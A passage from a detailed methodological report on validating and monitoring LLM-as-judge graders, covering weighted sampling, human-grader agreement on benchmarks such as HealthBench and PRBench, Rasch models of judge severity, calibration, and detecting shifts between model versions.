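Suppose the judge marked each of the ten criteria "met" on 180 reports and "unmet" on 20. A random sample of 200 verdicts would contain only about 20 marked "unmet", or about two per criterion. The staff therefore draw ten "met" and ten "unmet" verdicts for each criterion instead. Within each group, they include easy cases and difficult ones (those on which judges or repeated runs disagreed) in proportion to their numbers.

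This sample has far more "unmet" verdicts than the full set, so the staff have to weight the results. If a specialist agrees with 95 of the 100 "met" verdicts and 70 of the 100 "unmet" ones, the figures are:

| | In the sample | Projected to all 2,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 95 | 1,710 |
| Judge "met", specialist "unmet" | 5 | 90 |
| Judge "unmet", specialist "met" | 30 | 60 |
| Both "unmet" | 70 | 140 |
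| Agreement | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Judge's accuracy on met criteria | 76% | 97% |
| Judge's accuracy on unmet criteria | 93% | 61% |

The judge misses about four in ten failures by the weighted estimate, although the unweighted results make it look too strict. The estimate is imprecise because five errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate of 2% to 11%, so the judge might catch anywhere from 40% to nearly 80% of failures.

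### Grading blind and settling disputes

Two qualified people grade every case in the sample, using the same rubric and source passages as the judge. They work separately and do not see the judge's verdicts, which might sway them. The staff calculate the graders' agreement on each criterion before the two discuss anything. If they often disagree on a criterion, its wording probably needs work before anyone can attribute disagreements with the graders to errors by the judge.

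One human grader may not be reliable enough to check a judge against. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) checked a judge that had scored 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. They drew 60 of these, balanced by speaker, length and the model that wrote the interpretation, and three raters from a trained group of four scored each one from 1 to 5. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

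The graders then go through their disagreements and correct any slips, such as a missed sentence. If a disagreement comes from missing information or an ambiguous criterion, the staff can supply the information or clarify the wording. A third expert can decide what remains, but the judge should not, because that would bias the reference set in its favor. The staff keep the original labels because they will need them to compare the judge with an individual expert.

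Finally, the staff compare the judge with the settled labels, one criterion at a time, counting wrong "met" and wrong "unmet" verdicts separately, and read the errors. In the interview study, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked down sound inferences. When a speaker said "oh my god, that's a lot", a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human graders gave this interpretation an average of 4.89, but the judge gave it the equivalent of a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not stated the feeling. The judge also gave full marks to an interpretation that people rated 2.22, which stayed close to the topic of the remark. Han and colleagues chose the cases with the largest gaps, so these examples show the kinds of error the judge made but not how often it made them.

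### Sample size and clustering

For n unrelated verdicts with an agreement rate of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 verdicts and 90% agreement, that is about 4 percentage points either way. But verdicts on the same report are often related. When each report supplies m verdicts with a correlation of ρ between errors, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

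design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten verdicts per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The margin grows by the square root of that, to about 7 points. Spreading the same 200 verdicts over more reports makes the estimate more precise:

| Reports | Verdicts per report | Equivalent number of unrelated verdicts | Margin at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 71 | ±7.0 points |
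| 40 | 5 | 111 | ±5.6 points |
| 100 | 2 | 167 | ±4.6 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

The last row is the most precise but takes the most time, because the specialist has to read 200 reports and their sources. Grading 56 reports on all ten criteria would give about the same margin, and the extra verdicts take little time once someone has read a report.

A sample large enough to estimate overall agreement can be too small to estimate agreement on a single criterion. With 20 verdicts per criterion, the margin of error at 90% agreement is about 13 percentage points. The foundation should therefore spend more of its budget on the criteria that matter most, such as the one about sources.

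### HealthBench's grader and its physicians

OpenAI compared HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who had marked criteria "met" or "unmet". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader's macro F1 was 0.709. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. OpenAI concluded that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

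Physicians' agreement with each other is a modest standard for a judge to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and any two physicians grading the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", two unrelated verdicts would have disagreed 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was therefore only about 0.38 between two physicians.

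To find out why physicians disagree, Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts among its sources. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points, so retraining a few outliers would barely reduce disagreement.

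They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. This overstates the noise because their model had no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies, on which physicians agree. A kappa of 0.38 means that two physicians share about 38% of the variance. Differences between criteria explain 16 points of that, which leaves about 22 for real differences between cases. Disagreement about particular cases, including chance variation in each physician's judgment, is therefore closer to 60% of the variance than 82%.

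Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%. These figures come from conversations that a separate group of physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty.

This suggests that evaluators should give graders more context, but doing so may have a limited effect, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison was also observational, and conversations with missing context may have criteria that are harder to judge. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the part of HealthBench that tests whether a model seeks context.

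It was also hard to predict which cases would split the physicians. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model using features such as length and wording would pick the split one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator therefore cannot save much money by reserving the second expert for cases that look difficult.

No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined a difficult type of breast biopsy repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. The foundation could measure that inconsistency by having each specialist regrade about 20 cases after a few weeks.

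### PRBench and LexRubric

Specialists in law and finance agree more closely than HealthBench's physicians do. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) present 1,100 professional questions with 19,356 expert-written criteria. To choose a judge, they had two experts and three models grade GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to 101 of the questions.

| Grader | Kappa with an expert | Macro F1 with an expert | Highest macro F1 possible at that kappa |
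|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the first two judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other, and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. But the experts' kappa and macro F1 cannot both be correct for the same verdicts. With two possible verdicts, macro F1 cannot exceed (1 + κ) / 2, the limit in the last column. The judges' macro F1 scores are just below their limits, but the experts' score is above theirs. If the experts' macro F1 of 0.813 is right, their kappa was at least 0.626, slightly higher than any judge's.

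The difference is small either way. The experts graded roughly 3,500 verdicts, but if verdicts on the same reply had a correlation of 0.2, each kappa would have a margin of error of about 0.05. *PRBench* also reports 93.9% agreement among experts on whether the criteria were valid, not on whether the replies met them.

For *LexRubric*, the three legal experts graded six models' replies to 50 questions. They agreed with the main judge, Qwen3.6-27B, 79% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.589. HealthBench's physicians agreed with each other about 78% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.38. The kappas differ because the agreement expected by chance was about 50% for the legal verdicts and 65% for the medical ones.

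The legal study does not report how well the experts agreed with each other, so it does not show whether the judge matches an expert as well as a second expert would. The experts also received only about $1.50 per question to grade six replies on around 19 criteria each, so they may not have read very closely. The judge's ranking of the six models was more dependable than its individual verdicts. On average, it put 90% of pairs of models in the same order as an expert did.

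### What it means to match a second expert

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still distort the results. Suppose two experts each mark 60 of 100 criteria "met" and disagree on 20, ten in each direction. A judge marks "met" every criterion that either expert did, plus ten that neither did, for a total of 80. It agrees with each expert on 80 of the 100 verdicts, as often as the experts agree with each other. Kappa is also similar, at 0.55 between the judge and each expert and 0.58 between the two experts. But the judge marks 80% of the criteria "met", while each expert marks 60%.

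The foundation has to count errors in each direction because the judge's disagreements, unlike the experts', do not cancel out in the average. It should also look at the cases where the experts agreed. If experts mostly split on borderline cases, a third expert would rarely contradict a verdict that the first two shared, so a judge that often does is probably making a different kind of mistake.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts are each right 88.7% of the time and make unrelated errors. They would agree on 80% of verdicts, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them on 88.7%. If "met" and "unmet" were equally common, kappa would be 0.60 between the experts and 0.77 between the perfect judge and either expert. The best judges in *PRBench*, with a kappa of about 0.60, could therefore still have considerable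 room to improve.

Physicians' disagreement limits how well any grader can score on HealthBench, since no verdict can match both physicians when they split. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's score reflects this limit. But a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and one physician in every split case would agree with a randomly chosen physician about 89% of the time, compared with 78% agreement between physicians. GPT-4.1 performs about as well as another physician by this measure, but the evidence doesn't rule out a better grader.

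### Keeping the experts' disagreement

When experts still disagree after correcting slips and clarifying the criterion, a single label hides their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every label so that evaluators can tell a mistake from a verdict that a minority of physicians share.

Suppose five experts grade 200 verdicts and are unanimous on 160 but split three to two on the other 40. A judge that always gives the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen expert on all of the unanimous cases and 60% of the split ones, or 92% overall. The foundation should compare its judge with that figure instead of 100%. It should also report accuracy on the unanimous cases separately, because errors there are the hardest to excuse.

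Hiring many graders for every case is expensive. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases have only two graders, so most disagreements are ties. Two graders can show that a case is contested, but not whether nine in ten physicians would favor one side. The foundation could use two graders for most of the sample and add three more for the disputed cases on its most important criteria.

Even if the foundation keeps graders' disagreements, it may have to accept or reject a report, so someone must decide what happens when qualified people read a criterion differently. The staff might reject only reports that most experts would fail, or send every contested report to a person.

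### A minimum protocol for validating judges

Evaluators sometimes use public benchmarks that people have already labelled. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues had 21 judges from nine providers choose the better of two answers on three of these benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons based on experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

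On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points for all 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.511. The gap averaged about 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51 to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (either answer or a tie), and they put chance agreement at about one-third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If a quarter of the human labels were ties and a judge never answered "tie", 85% agreement on the rest would produce a kappa of about 0.42. Evaluators should calculate both measures on the same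 cases.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two judges that were highly repeatable but biased by position, with reliabilities across runs of 0.992 and 0.988. When the answers swapped places, Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench comparisons and 36.7% of JudgeBench comparisons, and Gemini changed its verdict on 12.2% and 21.9%. Random variation cannot explain this many changes in judges this repeatable.

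The study also gives a position-bias score, which measures how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%. The scores were 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. Without ties, the score could be at most half the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, or about 0.09 for Qwen and 0.06 for Gemini. Ties or a different calculation may have raised the scores, so the share of changed verdicts is the clearer evidence of bias.

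Judges' performance on one benchmark poorly predicted their performance on another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. This is partly because kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875.

From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a five-step protocol. The right-hand column adapts each step to the foundation's rubric.

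| Step in the protocol | Equivalent for rubric grading |
|---|---|
| Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure | Do the same for each criterion, with the four counts |
| Show each pair of answers in both orders and report position bias | Change the order of the criteria, or of "met" and "unmet" in the instructions, and count changed verdicts |
| Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses | Run it at least three times with the settings planned for the real work |
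| Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers | Test it on at least two kinds of report and on both factual and subjective criteria |
| If reliability across runs exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable | Check for effects of order however repeatable the judge is |

The thresholds in the last step are somewhat arbitrary. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a position bias of 0.094, although its verdict changed with the order of the responses on 18.8% of JudgeBench comparisons. Norman and colleagues limited or switched off the reasoning modes of most models that had them, so the same judges may behave differently with full reasoning.

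The protocol is useful for rejecting weak judges, but it does not require human labels from the evaluator's own task. It also does not measure how well the human graders agreed or check whether the judge's errors are mostly in the same direction, so the foundation would still need its own reference set.

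## Differences in strictness and changes between model versions

A reference set shows how strict a judge was on the day the staff checked it. Another judge may apply the same rubric more strictly, and the original judge may become stricter when its provider updates the model.

### An audit of 12 essay judges

Sunkavalli measured both differences in an August 2026 audit of essay grading. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays that people had already graded. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. ENEM essays receive 0 to 200 points for each of five competencies, in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English school essays scored by two trained raters. Each model scored each essay three times, although one model became unavailable before the English part.

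On the Portuguese essays, the strictest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient averaged 30 points above them, a gap of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Portuguese essays, points above or below human scores | Correlation with human scores | English essays, difference as a share of the scale |
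|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18% |

Trained human raters differ much less. The two raters of the English essays differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale on average, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient AI judges was 15% to 33%. Eleven judges naturally cover a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was about 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

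Severity also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 219 points apart on the Portuguese essays but within one percentage point on the English ones. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed their order much more (0.56). The foundation therefore has to measure severity with its own rubric and reports.

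Language models can be more lenient than people. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was the most lenient rater, an older kind of machine-learning model was the strictest, and human raters were in between.

The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who graded what. If those graders were lenient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would look stricter than it is, but the 219-point gap between the judges would be the same. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the scores, although no independent party confirmed when they were recorded.

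### Many-facet Rasch measurement

To separate the judges' severity from the quality of the essays, Sunkavalli used many-facet Rasch measurement. It extends the simple item response model for "met" and "unmet" verdicts to graded scores by comparing each score with the one just below it:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality of the essay − severity of the judge − difficulty of the competency − threshold for k

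P is the probability of a score, and the threshold is how hard it is to move up to that score from the one below. Each source of differences, such as the judge or the competency, is called a facet. The human scores set the zero point for severity.

For example, suppose an essay is on the border between 120 and 160 points for a competency, and its quality minus the difficulty and threshold is 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B has a severity of −0.38, so its log-odds of giving 160 over 120 are 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a severity of 2.34, so its log-odds are −1.84. If each model gives one of these two scores, Llama has a 71% chance of giving 160 and Claude has a 14% chance.

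The model is most useful when each judge has graded only some of the items, because simple averages would make a judge that happened to receive poor essays look strict. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge scored all the Portuguese essays, and simple averages ranked the judges in the same order as the model did.

Language models do not fit all of the many-facet Rasch model's assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that the standard version assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that severity does not depend on the order of grading. In the essay audit, run-to-run variance differed between judges by a factor of about six. A judge's scores for the five competencies also influenced one another more than the Rasch model allows, so Sunkavalli treats it as a description and also reports the results in points.

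Rasch measurement can also show whether judges use a scale as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to nine models that rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On three questions, including the one about violence, the thresholds were out of order, which happens when raters seldom use some of the middle answers. The models still agreed well on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), but its five answers did not work as five successive levels, so an evaluator might have to merge some of them.

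Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on a scale set by human ratings. They estimated the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty from those ratings, kept these values fixed, and estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. The foundation could do the same with reports that specialists have graded, to measure every new judge's severity against the same human standard.

Correcting for severity does not remove judges' disagreements about individual cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human and AI scores for 1,600 news summaries and measured how far the scores departed from each model's predictions. The quality estimates from three human experts and seven AI judges had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the two groups' departures had a correlation of only 0.09. Across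 the full panels of 8 people and 17 AI judges, the AI judges had more trouble than people with factual consistency and less with coherence.

Departures averaged over three experts are noisy, which lowers any correlation, and none of the judges had more than 14 billion parameters. Even so, the foundation should not assume that reports its specialists find easy are also easy for a judge.

### Halo in the essay scores

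Sunkavalli measured halo by using the Rasch model to remove the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity from each sub-score, and then correlating what remained. The correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.148 for the trained raters on two sets of English essays. The difference of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

That comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same qualities as the raters, and the result reversed:

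| | Judges, median | Judges, range | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters, but this comparison may be unfair to the humans. Their halo was between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model included the judges. With 11 judges and two humans, the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. If a human rater thinks an essay is better than those scores indicate, all of that rater's sub-scores will be higher than predicted, which looks like halo.

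Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Either way, the foundation can reduce halo by using separate calls, which cut median halo across six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Effects of repeats and calibration

Repeated runs made the essay scores more stable but barely more accurate. Using generalizability theory, Sunkavalli calculated that nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 across runs with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's average of three runs was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other. On one of these sets, the judge's typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the raters. On the fourth set, the best judge's error was slightly smaller than the difference between the raters, at 2.63 points compared with 2.74.

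Claude Sonnet 4.6's Portuguese scores show why repeats help so little. Its typical error after three runs, calculated as the root mean square, was 243 points. The squared error is the sum of its parts:

243² ≈ 189² from severity + about 25² from run-to-run variation + about 151² from other disagreements

The figure of 25 is based on the assumption that this judge's scores varied as much between runs as the average judge's. Under that assumption, an unlimited number of runs would reduce the typical error from 243 to 242, while removing the judge's severity would reduce it to 153. Setting the temperature to 0 changed the judges' average scores by no more than 9 points.

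Calibration, which adjusts a judge's scores to match a trusted set, removed much more of the error. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average difference from the human scores on a small set of essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores on 400 others. The typical error, averaged over the judges, fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line conversion, which can also stretch the scale, lowered the error to 154, but a more flexible method did worse, at 178.

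Even after calibration, the judges were not reliable enough to decide who passes. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones.

One reason is that a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Noise in the human scores would produce part of this pattern, because essays with very high scores include some that the graders overrated. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by using one rater's scores to sort the essays and the other's to measure the judges' errors. The pattern remained on two sets of essays, disappeared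 on one and reversed on another. The foundation should therefore compare the judge's scores with those of its specialist, separately for strong and weak reports, before subtracting one number from every score.

### Shifts between versions

The audit included five model version changes. The table shows the shift in average score as a share of the scale, where a minus sign means the newer version was stricter. The English figures come from the averages over the four sets.

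| Change | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5% | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3% | +3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1% | −2.0% |

All five shifts on the Portuguese essays were statistically significant. The largest, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, was 133 points. On the English essays, the same version change made the judge slightly more lenient on average, so a shift measured on one task may not have the same direction on another.

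Agreement with people changed as well as severity in at least four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that version changes would alter only severity. The foundation can therefore use a drop in kappa to detect a change, but not to tell its direction.

All the models ran on one company's platform, so the shifts may come partly from how the platform served them. The effect on the foundation's scores would be the same either way.

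### Changes of origin, order and resolution

An update can do more than make a judge stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment of one quality, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is that quality's weight. The constant b sets how strict the judge is overall, and g converts the total into a score. If only b changes, the scale's origin shifts. If the weights change, the order of some items changes. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses resolution and gives different items the same score.

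Six invented scores out of 10 illustrate why the distinction matters. In each case, the new judge's average is one point higher than the old judge's, so the foundation subtracts one point from every score.

| Report | Old judge | New origin: raw, corrected | New order: raw, corrected | Lost resolution: raw, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 |
| B | 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | 7, 6 |
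| C | 5 | 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 7, 6 |
| D | 6 | 7, 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 6 |
| E | 7 | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | 7, 6 |
| F | 8 | 9, 8 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5, 5.5 | 6.5, 5.5 | 6.5, 5.5 |

The correction restores the average in every case, but it restores the individual scores only when the origin is all that changed. With a pass mark of 6, the old judge passes D, E and F. When the order changes, C, E and F pass on the corrected scores, and no formula that keeps the new judge's ranking can put D back above C. When resolution is lost, five reports pass with identical scores, so B can't be distinguished from F by score.

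### Three open-weight upgrades

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight models, whose files they could keep fixed. The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals with known reviews. Forty-eight served as anchors, of which 12 were sound, 12 were flawed and 24 were ordinary. The table gives the average shifts, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

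| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, not significant | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | Resolution |

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. It also separated the sound anchors from the flawed ones much better than the old version. A change in how a model ranks items can therefore be an improvement, even though it makes old and new scores hard to compare.

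Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read a few of them would probably not have noticed the problem. When it only had to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt reduced the share of anchors that received the most common score from 90% to 65%, and when the model reviewed computer code, the most common score's share was only 31%. The failure therefore depended on the prompt and the task as well as the model.

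Zhang and Yang also report that upgrading the model changed 37% of the top 30% of proposals for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some change is normal, since running the same version of Qwen a second time replaced 24% to 29% of its top group. Zhang and Yang put the excess over repeat runs at 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. But these figures imply total changes of about 38%, 52% and 34%, which match the first set only for Qwen. For Mistral, the tie-breaking rule may explain the difference, because 86% of pairs had equal scores, so the rule largely decides which proposals are in the top group. The 93% figure is better evidence that the judge had stopped working.

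Even Qwen's upgrade did more than shift every score by the same amount. A linear conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores shifted. Much of that variation was probably noise, because Qwen's shifts on individual proposals were not very repeatable (a correlation of 0.25 between two sets of runs). Gemma's shifts were much more repeatable (0.81), so the change in how it ranks proposals is well established.

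Differences in what the versions know do not appear to explain the shifts. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical factual notes on each proposal, and the gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 SD, which was not significant. But the notes covered about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, so better notes might have narrowed it more.

Newer judges are not consistently stricter. On the same anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than the cheaper V4 Flash.

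### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

If the foundation's scores fall in July, either the research assistant or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the judge rescore a fixed set of anchors, which are old reports that people have already graded. A decline in the research assistant cannot affect the scores on these reports, so if those scores move, the judge has changed.

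Li's system scores new items as usual and has the current judge rescore one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. It tests for a change by placing notional bets that the judge has become stricter or more lenient. The stake for "stricter" starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If λ is 1 and the gap is 0.1 below its usual value at every anchor, the stake grows by 10% each time and passes 100 after 49 anchors. If the judge has not changed, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

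A standard statistical test does not keep this guarantee if staff repeat it after every new score, because each repeat is another chance for a false alarm. In Li's simulations, a standard test used this way raised an alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

A second set of bets tracks the scores of new items to detect a fall in quality. If only this set raises an alarm, the system has probably changed. If both sets do, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, provided that the anchor alarm comes before the new-item alarm or within a fixed number of items after it. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new items and may trigger the new-item alarm first.

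Li tested the method on chatbot replies in 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items each, with a change after item 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams with 50 anchors, 37 with 150 and all 60 with 200. But the larger sets were also checked more often, with the rate rising from one check per 20 items to one per five. After the change, the judge rescored anchors about 45, 112 and 180 times in total for the three set sizes. The number of checks may therefore matter more than the number of anchors.

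This replacement could not test whether the method identifies the wrong cause, because the new judge was more lenient and the other alarm responds only to falling scores. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams, and in all 120 on a second dataset of summaries. The system had also got worse in half of those streams. The rule does not report this, so a team would have to check its product again after correcting the judge.

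The method is slow for a project of the foundation's size. On the chatbot replies, the median delay was 498 items for the new model and 370 for the stricter prompt, but the foundation has only 200 reports. Its staff should rescore the whole anchor set before each new batch instead.

### A monitoring procedure

These methods fit together into a routine that the foundation can follow:

1. **Pin the version.** The staff choose a dated model version where the provider offers one, and save the prompt and settings with every batch of scores.
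2. **Keep an anchor set.** They choose reports that cover the range of quality, including some with known failures, and save the judge's scores from several runs. The specialist grades them too. Detecting a change requires only the judge's old scores, but the human grades show whether the new ones are better.
3. **Rescore on a schedule.** The current judge grades the anchors again before each batch, and any replacement grades them before it goes into use.
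4. **Test the shift.** The staff subtract each anchor's old score from its new one and check whether the average difference is distinguishable from zero. They do the same for each criterion, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total.
5. **Calibrate, rescore or withhold.** The right response depends on what changed.

Sunkavalli also used 12 fixed essays as canaries, small samples that reveal a sudden change. Every judge scored them at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of the study. When the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4, all 12 requests failed, which revealed the problem within hours. The canaries did not catch any model that changed while still returning scores, so the audit did not show how well they detect such changes.

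For the last step, Zhang and Yang propose three tests, in this order:

| Test on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are the same, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Do not use the new judge |
| The old and new versions rank the anchors less alike than either version does on a second run | Rescore old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
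| More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Calibrate |

The ranking test is too sensitive as written. It would flag all four upgrades for which Zhang and Yang had repeated runs, including Qwen's, which they describe as mainly a change of origin, and GPT-5.4 to 5.5, for which they recommend calibration. On the GPT anchors, the rank correlation was 0.85 between the versions and 0.89 and 0.92 within them, a small difference for 48 proposals. The foundation could instead count how many anchors cross the pass mark when the old judge regrades them, and compare that with how many cross under the new judge. If the counts are 5 and 7 out of 48, there is little evidence that the ranking has changed. If 20 cross under the new judge even after calibration, the staff should regrade the old reports.

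The first test needs adapting for criteria with only two verdicts, because one verdict will always make up at least half of the results. The staff can add deliberately broken reports to the anchors and check that the new judge still fails them.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds by convention, after they had seen much of the data. They then applied the first and third tests unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs and classified both as cases for calibration. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave scores on different sides of the pass mark for 33% of 220 further proposals, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the 33% to 19%.

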